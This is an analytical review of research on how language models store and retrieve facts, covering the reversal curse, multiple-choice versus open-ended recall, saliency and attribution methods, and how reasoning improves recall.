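Listing the possible answers usually raises scores. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that eleven recent models averaged 66% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when given the options and 51% without them. Much of that difference could be luck, since guessing on the questions they couldn't answer would by itself raise 51% to about 63%, but the options did no harm on average.

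Some models know an answer and still pick the wrong option, but this is less common than the reverse. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, 19% of the question-and-model pairs were correct only with options and 6% only without. On one question, all five models gave the right answer unaided, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option. Excluding partly correct answers, models failed the multiple-choice version of about 22% of the questions they could answer unaided. The equivalent figure for Llama 2 7B on description-first facts is at least 71%.

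Fine-tuned facts are a special case, however. Llama 2 7B's name-first scores also fell, from 92.3% to 65.3%, when the question gave the name and listed four descriptions. This question asks by name and in the trained direction, so neither the reversal curse nor the thinking bias should lower the scores, and some of the difficulty must come from something else.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) found a similar loss in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They taught models invented facts, such as which animal a city is famous for, using ten plain wordings for each fact. All three models then answered every direct question correctly, but on multiple-choice versions Llama 3 8B scored only 58.2%, Gemma 7B 53.1% and Llama 3 70B 42.5%. The paper's example questions name the city and ask for the animal, so the models lost accuracy even when the question included the name.

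Zhang and colleagues argue that the models had mostly learned which words occur together, and much less about how they are related. As evidence, they compared the probability the models gave the answer after a true statement and after its negation. For example, a model that understands the fact should give "Paris" a much higher probability after "The capital city of France is" than after "The capital city of France is not". For the invented facts, the trained models gave the answer about the same probability in both cases.

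They then rewrote the training text so that the answer no longer stood out as a neighbouring word. For example, a text might assign a colour to each of several cities and then say which colour the capital has. After training on such text, Llama 3 8B scored 98.8% on multiple choice, so the loss comes from how the model learned the facts, not from an inability to handle options.

Word co-occurrence is another possible explanation for the drop from 92.3% to 65.3% that Lin and colleagues found on name-first facts. But it doesn't explain why accuracy is so much lower on description-first facts, because names and descriptions occur together equally often in both groups.

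Another result from Zhang and colleagues may connect the two explanations. They undid training's changes to the weights, a few layers at a time. After training on plain statements, open-ended recall depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third. Subject enrichment at a name also happens in the early layers. A description-first fact might therefore be stored mainly in the middle layers, as a prediction of the name that the model makes after reading the whole description, with little stored at the name itself. The model would then recall the fact in open-ended questions but fail on it in multiple choice. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare name-first with description-first facts.

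Models also often fail to use fine-tuned facts when a question requires two of them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts until they answered at least 97% of direct questions correctly. In one example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo, so it describes IGFBP3 without naming it. The models answered 5% to 18% of such questions correctly.

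The models did much better, at 77% to 98%, when a question named two entities and asked what they had in common. Starting from names may have helped, but these questions are also easier because the model has often already memorised the answer for each name, so it may not need to combine anything.

### How far the result extends

Lin and colleagues based their finding about description-first facts on a small amount of artificial data. The name-first and description-first groups contained different people, and the researchers did not swap the groups to check whether the result held. A systematic difference between the groups is unlikely, since Berglund and colleagues had paired names and descriptions at random. The pattern also appeared when Lin and colleagues used very long names or replaced the people with books.

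The differences between fine-tuning on 1,800 short documents and pretraining probably matter more. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B and 13B chose the right name from four options for 95.6% and 99.8% of questions that described real celebrities. Lin and colleagues had selected celebrities whom the models could already identify from their descriptions, such as J.K. Rowling and Thomas Edison. Pretraining presumably covers such people in both orders, so the models can recall the relevant facts from their names. The chance scores therefore apply to facts that appeared in training only with the description first. Many obscure facts may fit that pattern, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

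The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the leading closed models of the time. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the multiple-choice test with description-first facts, so we don't know whether current models would also score at chance.

The results for name-first facts have more support. Calderon and colleagues found that, in 13 recent models, listing the answer options also removed the disadvantage of reverse questions about real facts.

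Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, ran a stricter version of the open-ended test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added training examples in which the model had to output a random name from the dataset, which removed the likely reason for the older Gemini model's near-zero score. The model still failed to produce the name from the description, even with 16 attempts per question.

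Training the model to reason in writing before answering improved its performance. When asked about a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, for example, it went through the invented celebrities one by one, recalled what each had done and moved on if the description didn't fit. It was therefore recalling descriptions from names, the direction in which it had learned the facts. Its accuracy on a single attempt remained low because it still had to think of the right name and often made mistakes when checking candidates. A multiple-choice question removes the first difficulty by supplying the name.

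## What do written recall steps and saliency scores show?

The multiple-choice scores show that listing names helps a model with name-first facts, while it still guesses on description-first facts. They don't show what the model does with the names. To investigate this, Lin and colleagues asked models to write down a relevant fact before answering and checked whether it began with a name. They also used the network's internals to estimate how much the names and descriptions in a question influence the answer. The written facts began with names more often than with descriptions, and names had more estimated influence on the answer. However, a model that doesn't use names as retrieval keys could also produce both results.

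### Asking for the fact before the answer

The first test used *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Lin and colleagues prompted the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall and then choose an option. They asked for the format "Based on the fact that …, I choose …" so that a program could extract the fact. If the fact's first few words matched a name in the question or the options, the program counted the fact as starting with a name.

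In this test, four of the fine-tuned models (the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna) answered 4,800 questions about the fictitious people. The original chat models, without fine-tuning, also answered 3,576 questions about 149 real celebrities, such as James Cameron, "director of Titanic and Avatar".

The table shows how often the written fact began with a name, as a range over the four models.

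| Facts | Name-to-description questions | Description-to-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious people, name-first | 100% | 82.1–97.4% |
| Fictitious people, description-first | 90.1–99.1% | 70.5–89.0% |
| Real celebrities | 96.8–99.8% | 90.9–98.0% |

The figures exclude about 5% of the fine-tuned Vicuna 13B's replies that contained no usable fact, such as "I am not sure".

The most informative facts are those that the models were trained on with the description first. When a question gave a name and listed four descriptions, the models began with a description, as in training, in at most 10% of their replies. As the thinking bias predicts, they nearly always began with the name, from which they could recall almost nothing.

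However, ordinary English also tends to put names at the start of a sentence. In Lin and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, 76.9% had a name as their subject. A model that writes normal prose after "Based on the fact that" would therefore begin with a name most of the time, regardless of how it retrieved the fact. How often a model begins with a name also depends on its training. On description-to-name questions, all four models did so 6 to 19 percentage points less often for description-first facts than for name-first facts.

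### The wrong composer

In one example of how this can go wrong, the researchers asked the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to match the description of the composer of the symphony "Abyssal Melodies" with one of four names: Uriah Hawthorne (the right answer), Xavier Pendleton, Aurora Chamberlain and Katrina Shelton. The model wrote that Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

Lin and colleagues present this as recall that starts from a name and fails because the model cannot get from names to descriptions. It is hard to establish from the reply that recall started from a name. The model retrieved nothing about Pendleton, who has a different description in the training data. It wrote his name and then attached the description from the question, changing only "renowned" to "ingenious".

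A model writes from left to right, so it had settled on Pendleton before it wrote the sentence about him that looks like a reason for the choice. The same is true of correct replies. For a question about the director of "A Journey Through Time", the model wrote that Daphne Barrington was the director and chose her. By the time it had written "Daphne", the recall that produced the name had already happened inside the network, and only the letter of the option was left to find. The written sentence doesn't show whether that recall began with the four names or with the film.

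*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites studies in which models justified an answer without mentioning the cue in the prompt that had led them to it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured how often a model's answer depends on the steps it has written. Their models followed chains of two to six invented facts in the prompt and stated each intermediate result. The researchers then replaced the internal vectors at one stated result with vectors from a run in which that result was different. The final answer changed to the one implied by the replacement in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 54.8% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. This shows that an answer can depend on written steps, but here the model needed each result to find the next one, whereas in the description-to-name questions, a fact that begins with a name contains the answer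 from the start.

### Writing the fact first changes the scores

The accuracy of the replies is more informative than their first words. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly after writing down a fact. Brackets show the percentage-point change from that model's score without written recall.

| Model | Name-first, name → description | Name-first, description → name | Description-first, name → description | Description-first, description → name |
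|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.3 (+32.0) | 56.5 (−8.3) | 27.2 (−1.0) | 42.2 (+15.4) |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.0 (+29.2) | 48.9 (−21.4) | 24.6 (−0.9) | 44.0 (+16.2) |
| Vicuna 7B | 96.5 (+28.8) | 60.2 (−11.0) | 30.1 (+2.6) | 47.8 (+19.0) |
| Vicuna 13B | 78.8 (+11.2) | 33.0 (−39.3) | 19.3 (−6.8) | 27.7 (+2.9) |

Lin and colleagues point out that name-first facts score higher than description-first facts both with and without written recall. That is true in every row, but the four columns changed in very different ways.

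The results in the first column fit recall from names well. The question supplies a name, and the model writes out the description it has learned for that name, then only has to find the matching option. Three of the models became almost perfect when they did this. The models had evidently already learned these facts but had trouble using them without writing them down. But an account based only on training order predicts the same result.

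The third column also fits. Here the models began with a name that brought up nothing useful, and they continued to guess.

In the second column, writing down a fact made all four models worse. These questions list four names and ask about name-first facts, so name-anchored recall should work best here. But the format has room for only one fact, so a model can't write down facts about each name and compare them. If it starts with a name, it must pick the right person before writing anything about any of the four. Longer reasoning removes this restriction, and Calderon and colleagues found that it narrows the gap between direct and reverse questions in recent models.

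The fourth column is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. If listing names made the link from description to name unusable, scores should have stayed at chance (25%), but three of the four models rose to between 42% and 48%, at least two standard errors above chance.

The thinking bias might still explain the improvement if it came entirely from replies that did not begin with a name. In 29.5% of its replies to these questions, Llama 2 7B began in some other way, presumably with the description. Suppose that it was then as accurate as on open-ended questions (93.6%) and that it guessed whenever it began with a name. Its score would be

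0.295 × 0.936 + 0.705 × 0.25 = 0.452,

or 45%, which is close to the actual 42.2%. On this reading, the model fails when it starts from a name and succeeds when it starts from the description, just as the hypothesis says.

The same calculation does not match the other models' scores. It gives 32% for Llama 2 13B, which scored 44.0%, and 37% for Vicuna 7B, which scored 47.8%. Even if every reply that began in another way was correct, the replies that began with a name must have been right about 37% of the time in Llama 2 13B and 35% in Vicuna 7B. Both figures are above the guessing rate, but with so few people the difference could be luck. For Vicuna 13B the calculation gives 40%, but the model scored only 27.7%. It did poorly in every column, including one score below chance, so it may have had trouble with the format.

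A reply could begin with the right name more often than chance because the model has already processed the description in the question before it starts to write. If the description brings up "Uriah Hawthorne", the model can write his name first and the description second, even though the recall began with the description.

These results contradict the strong version of the thinking bias, in which names in a question prevent the model from using the description at all. They fit a weaker version, in which models tend to rely on names but can still use a description when they have to write out a fact instead of an answer letter. In description-to-name questions, most of the advantage of name-first facts depended on how the models had to answer, since written recall reduced it from 38–48 percentage points to 5–14.

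### How a saliency score works

Since written steps may not show what a network actually did, Lin and colleagues also looked at attention directly. An attention weight shows how much one position draws on another, but a large weight doesn't mean that the information affected the answer. A *saliency score* therefore multiplies the weight by a gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. (The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability.)

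They took their formula from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, who used it to study how models learn from examples in a prompt. For layer *l*, it is

I_l = |Σ_h A_h,l ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h,l|.

A_h,l is the table of attention weights for head *h* in layer *l*. Each layer has several heads, each with its own weights. ∂L/∂A_h,l is a table of the same size containing the gradient of the loss L for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The formula adds up the results over all heads, and the bars mean absolute value. The entry I_l(t, k) estimates how much token *k* influences position *t* through attention in layer *l*.

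The score multiplies a weight by its gradient because setting a weight A with gradient g to zero changes the loss by roughly −A × g. The score is the size of that estimated change, so it doesn't show whether the link lowers or raises the loss.

To compare names with descriptions, Lin and colleagues took *t* to be the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the letter of its chosen option. They then averaged the scores over the tokens of each name and each description:

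S_nt = (sum of I_l(t, k) over the tokens of the name) / (number of tokens in the name)

S_dt = (sum of I_l(t, k) over the tokens of the description) / (number of tokens in the description)

If a question contained several names or several descriptions, they used the highest average among them.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a layer has two heads and "Daphne" and "Barrington" are one token each.

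| Token | Head 1: weight × gradient | Head 2: weight × gradient | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.01 | 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Barrington | 0.20 × (−0.5) = −0.10 | 0.10 × 0.2 = +0.02 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The name's average score is (0.02 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.05. If a description has six tokens with scores of 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it averages 0.18 / 6 = 0.03, so by this measure the name has more influence in this layer. At "Barrington", the effects of the two heads partly cancel because one pushes towards the target answer and the other away from it.

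### Names outweigh descriptions in the later layers

Lin and colleagues computed these scores for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. They tested the original models on 5,900 questions about real celebrities and the fine-tuned ones on 2,400 questions about the fictitious people. They instructed the models to reply with a letter and ended each prompt with "Here is my answer:", so that the first token of the reply would be the chosen option. On the celebrity questions, between 94% and 99.8% of first tokens were correct.

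In both models, names scored clearly higher than descriptions in the middle and later layers, whether the question gave the name and listed descriptions or gave a description and listed names. In the fine-tuned models, descriptions sometimes scored higher in the first few layers of name-to-description questions, but names soon scored higher. This layer pattern agrees with the attention-blocking experiments by Geva and colleagues, in which the last position drew on the subject's name mainly in the middle and upper layers.

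The paper also maps the saliency scores for questions about description-first facts. In the multiple-choice version, the scores are concentrated on the names. The open-ended version contains no candidate names, so part of the contrast between the two versions comes from the wording of the questions.

### Names as answer options

In a description-to-name question, the four answer options are names. The model has to process the options to choose a letter, so the names would influence its answer even if it had recalled the person entirely from the description.

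Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how models make this choice. They took questions that a model answered correctly and moved the right option, for example from A to B. Then they copied the vector at the last position from one version into the other, one layer at a time, to see where the answer changed. In models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, attention in one to three middle layers was responsible for the choice. In the Olmo model, the same layer was decisive for a task that needed no stored knowledge, in which the prompt said that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is and listed four colours.

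In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) identified individual attention heads that select options in this way, mostly in the middle layers. Switching these heads off in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its multiple-choice accuracy almost to chance. They also found two such heads in layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Lin and colleagues analysed. Names should therefore get high saliency scores in the middle layers on description-to-name questions, whether or not names are retrieval keys.

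Name-to-description questions are a stronger test, because the descriptions are now the options and the name appears only in the question. The rule of taking the highest average also works against names here. The highest of four uncertain numbers tends to be larger than a single one, so the rule favours names when there are four names and descriptions when there are four descriptions. Names still scored higher. (Lin and colleagues also tried the mean over the options instead of the maximum and found a similar but weaker pattern.)

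But Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the option-selecting heads mostly read the line break after an option instead of the words in it. Earlier layers have already collected the option's meaning at that position. The description's score omits any influence that passes through the line break, because the line break is not part of the description. This would make descriptions look less important in the questions that provide the stronger test.

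A more basic difficulty is that a high saliency score for the name shows that the model used the name, but not that it retrieved anything with it. The answer to these questions depends on the name in either direction of recall. Even a model that recalled names from the listed descriptions would still have to compare them with the name in the question.

### Short names and long descriptions

Averaging over tokens also favors names over descriptions. In the worked example, the name has the higher average (0.05 against 0.03), but the description has the higher total (0.18 against 0.10). The average measures influence per token, while the total comes closer to the influence of the whole phrase, so the better measure depends on the question.

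The difference could be large in the real data. The descriptions of the fictitious people average 19.2 tokens, including words such as "the" and "of" that probably carry little information. If a name has five tokens, its average saliency score must be almost four times the description's for the totals to be equal. Lin and colleagues compared only the averages.

Their fine-tuning experiment with very long names (21.8 tokens on average) shows that brevity doesn't explain the accuracy results. They did not compute saliency scores for those names, though doing so would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference comes from averaging.

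### Errors in gradient-based scores

A gradient describes what happens when a weight changes very slightly, but the score uses it to estimate what would happen if the weight disappeared. Mathematically, if δ is the size of a change to some part of the network, the effect on the output is

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes along the way. Saliency scores keep only the first term. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that such first-order methods can underestimate a token's influence or miss it entirely.

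Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of a closely related method, *attribution patching*, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing the output of an attention head or another component. They compared these estimates with the results of actually making the replacements. On factual-recall prompts, the average error for the five most influential components was between 42% and 69% of the whole range of true effects, depending on the model, and was 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. Errors on two other kinds of task were smaller, between 7% and 44%.

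Their results do not measure the error in attention saliency, which applies gradients to individual attention weights. The comparison between names and descriptions also depends only on which score is higher, and gradient methods are better at ranking than at estimating sizes. In the same study, the correlation between estimated and true rankings ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual mistakes could still be serious. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th in the estimates.

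*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a component's error tends to be consistent across prompts of the same task. If the method overestimates the influence of names in one multiple-choice question, it may therefore do so in all of them. Using 5,900 questions would mostly cancel out random errors, but not necessarily consistent ones.

Attention adds a further complication because the weights at each position must add up to 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the model ignores one token, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output stays the same. They prove that in such cases, gradients taken before the weights are scaled to add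 up to 1 are close to zero, which hides the importance of both tokens.

Lin and colleagues used the gradient of the scaled weights, so the proof doesn't apply to their scores. Their method has the opposite problem in this example. If one takes the gradient of the output itself, each token scores 0.5, although the model could do without either one. The method scores each weight as if it could be removed without affecting the others. Nobody has measured whether this favours names over descriptions.

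### Experiments that would test the direction of recall

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes gradient scores as a quick way to find candidates for slower experiments that change the network and observe the result. Wang and colleagues used their own scores this way. The scores suggested that models collect information from a prompt's examples at the label words, such as "Positive" and "Negative". The researchers then stopped the label words from attending to earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' output considerably, while doing it in the last five layers or to randomly chosen other words had little effect. Lin and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

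Without access to the network's internals, researchers could still test whether starting from names causes the failure. They would write the opening of the recalled fact themselves and let the model continue. For the question about "Abyssal Melodies", one version would begin with the description and leave the model to supply the name, and another would begin with one of the four names. If starting from names is the cause, the first version should bring accuracy on description-first facts close to the open-ended level of about 90%. The test would not show what happens when a model answers with a letter straight away.

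That requires a change inside the network, but blocking attention to the names would not be enough. The model needs the names to choose an option, so its accuracy would fall wherever recall had started. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane offer a better model for the design, because each of their replacements predicted a particular new answer. An experiment on name-anchored recall could do the same with two copies of one model:

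1. Fine-tune the first copy on the original name-first facts. Fine-tune the second on the same sentences with two descriptions exchanged, so that Cora Bellingham directed "A Journey Through Time" instead of Daphne Barrington.
2. Ask both copies who directed the film, with both women among the options. The prompt is the same, so differences between their internal vectors come from what training has stored.
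3. While the first copy answers, replace its vectors at the four names with those from the second copy. In a separate run, replace the vectors at the description instead.

If the model recalls descriptions from the names, replacing the vectors at the names should change its answer from Barrington to Bellingham. If it recalls the name from the description, replacing the vectors at the description should change the answer. The names come after the description, so their vectors could already contain something recalled from it. The researchers would have to stop the names from attending to the description and check that the model can still answer. They would also have to confirm that vectors from one copy work in the other, for example by exchanging them on questions about facts that both copies share.

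The same procedure could explain the chance-level scores on description-first facts. This time, one copy would have learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", and the other that Leona Hargrove did. In the open-ended question, replacing the first copy's vectors at and just after the description with the second copy's should change the answer from Hawthorne to Hargrove, which would confirm that the description retrieves a name. If the same replacement had no effect when the question listed four names, the model would be failing to use a link that it uses in the open-ended question, as the thinking-bias explanation holds. If the replacement did shift the model's choices towards Hargrove, recall from the description would still be influencing the answer, and the cause of the failure would have to lie in how the model selects an option.

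## Is a fact that a description fails to retrieve missing from the model?

When a model cannot name someone from a description, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers could tell these cases apart because they had written the training text and could check that the model answered correctly in the trained direction. This is much harder with real facts, since developers rarely disclose their training data. Calderon and colleagues therefore developed a test that needs only a model's answers, and found that the leading models had stored nearly all of a large sample of Wikipedia facts, including most of those they failed to recall.

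### How to test for a stored fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts, each linking two entities. The *subject* is the entity that comes first in the Wikipedia text, and the *object* is the later one. A *direct question* asks for the object, and a *reverse question* asks for the subject. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks who the bassist was, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

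*Encoding* means that the model's weights contain the fact in some form. To test for it, Calderon and colleagues give the model the start of the article, typically about 100 words, up to just before the object. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question that replaces the unfinished sentence. The text doesn't contain the answer, but it closely resembles what the model probably read in training. They switch off reasoning because the model could otherwise work out an answer it hadn't stored.

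*Recall* means that the model can produce the fact without this help. It is tested with four short questions, a direct and a reverse question in two wordings each. Each question also has a multiple-choice version with three plausible wrong options.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the score for question *q* is

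g(q) = c / (c + i).

A model has encoded a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It can recall the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four short questions.

### Leading models store more than they can recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives percentages of all facts for five of them.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded and recalled without reasoning | Encoded and recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
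|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

(The rows leave out a few facts, under 1%, that a model got right with reasoning although it had failed the encoding tasks.)

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. Among the Gemma models, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that it had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

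The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall, because one success is enough for encoding while recall requires four. A model that answers the direct question every time but never the reverse one counts as unable to recall the fact. GPT-5's results show how much this matters. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly, 74% when asked in reverse and about 65% (61.6 / 95.3) both ways. The share that it recalled in at least one direction is therefore about

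82.9 + 74 − 65 = 92%.

The model failed on both the direct and the reverse questions for only about 8% of its encoded facts. It could answer only the direct questions for another 18%, and only the reverse ones for 9%.

Obscure facts are also harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. It recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. This may be because an obscure fact appears in fewer wordings and orders during training, so a question is less likely to resemble any of them.

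A model tested on Wikipedia facts might still use the surrounding article to infer an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling the training. The study first taught two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other also saw the facts in four other forms, including "Capital of A: B". Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

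Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts tested. On the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy with varied training scored 97.7% and the other scored 0.0%. The copy that scored 0.0% had learned the capitals, since it could complete the statements, but had not learned to retrieve them from this kind of prompt. When Jang and colleagues replaced the vector at the end of the failing prompt with the one from the statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

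Both prompts contain the name, so a name alone is not always enough to retrieve a fact. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval also depends on how the question is worded. Wording may matter less in large models, which have been trained on many kinds of question. Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions, and found no significant difference.

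### Direct and reverse questions

All the models in the WikiProfile study except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from direct ones. The difference persisted when the researchers compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. It also persisted when they included facts that the models had not encoded. They needed this second check because the encoding tasks ask for the same entity as the direct questions, so selecting only encoded facts could have produced the difference.

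In multiple choice, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that, for name-first facts, listing the names made up for the model's inability to produce them. If the options include "Love and Money", the model can recall what it has stored under that name, including Paterson, and so use the fact in the order it probably learned it.

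Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. The multiple-choice scores don't establish this, because a link from the band to Paterson is enough to pick the right option. The encoding tasks also test only the link from subject to object. So when a model fails a reverse question about an encoded fact, its weights contain the fact but may lack the link the question needs. The one-fact memory described earlier had the same limitation.

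For most facts, though, GPT-5 must have some route from object to subject, since it answered 74% of reverse questions without options or reasoning.

The study measures the effect of order but doesn't isolate the effect of names. Paterson is the object in the example only because Wikipedia mentions the band first. The reverse question contains both his name and Friends Again, so a model that starts recall from names has two names to use. WikiProfile also doesn't separate facts that Wikipedia states name-first from those it states description-first, so it can't show whether listing names stops a model from using a description-first fact, as happened in the fine-tuned models.

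Some reverse questions also include an extra detail to make the answer unique. One asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. The director's name alone might be enough for the model to recall the film, even if it has no link from the festival to the film. The nine-point gap in GPT-5 may therefore underestimate how much harder it is to recall a fact purely in reverse.

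### Reasoning helps most with reverse questions

When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its recall improved by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from nine points to two. Reasoning narrowed the gap in most of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the four Gemma models, which had not been specially trained to reason and were only told to think step by step.

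These gains are surprising because each question asks for a single fact, with no obvious steps to work through. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up occasionally. That might raise a model from no correct answers in eight to two, but it would not make the model correct nearly every time. In the models with reasoning training, consistently correct answers became more common. (In the Gemma models they became rarer, so there variety may be the right explanation.)

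Alternatively, the model may work out the answer from other facts, or reasoning may help it reach the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues favour the second explanation because reasoning helped more with facts the model had encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer.

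Reasoning is less reliable when a complete answer has several parts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions for which sources give more than one account. Reasoning helped some leading models recall all the accounts, but the benefit was inconsistent.

No direct and reverse scores appear to exist for models released in the second half of 2026. The newest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, date from late 2025.

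### Extra computation and related facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning helps with such simple questions. It used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified, which contains difficult factual questions, and EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" With reasoning switched on, models more often gave at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts, so reasoning did more than make likely answers more likely. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

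The first mechanism is extra computation. Each token a model writes before answering gives it another pass through its layers. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

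With real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Meaningless filler therefore produced most of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. But over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made results worse.

The second mechanism is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length, so the content of the facts also helped.

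In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. The researchers then deleted the statement that identified the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list, and it answered correctly without reasoning. When they gave it filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

Priming can also mislead the model when the facts it recalls are wrong. On EntityQuestions, reasoning that contained only correct facts led to a correct answer 71.1% of the time, and reasoning with at least one false fact did so 32.2% of the time. Part of the difference is because models make more mistakes on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

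Both mechanisms might help when a question starts from a description. If a model writes "Daphne Barrington" while reasoning, the name goes through the early layers at the next positions, so enrichment can happen even if the model first identified her only in its middle layers. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this, and every EntityQuestions template includes a name.

### Training models to bring out stored facts

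Ying, Yang and colleagues used factual priming as a training method in *From Storage to Access* (August 2026). They gave a model a question that required several facts, and up to ten related facts, none of which contained the answer. The model wrote additional facts, and a second model, which was not trained in this process, used the combined list to answer. The first model earned a reward when the second answered correctly, so it learned to write facts that made the answer easier to find.

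For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. On one of these sets, the researchers also had the trained and untrained models write facts without being given any related ones. Answers were correct 30.0% of the time with the trained model's facts and 24.2% with the untrained model's, so the improvement does not depend on supplying related facts.

Across six models, Ying and colleagues attributed 80–96% of the added facts to the models' own weights. They did so whenever the supplied facts did not imply the new one, so an invented statement would also count. They then tested only correct additions, hiding the last entity in each. The trained 7-billion-parameter model filled in 35.2% of the hidden entities, while untrained models with up to 72 billion parameters filled in less than 27%. But the trained model had an advantage because it had written these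 facts itself.

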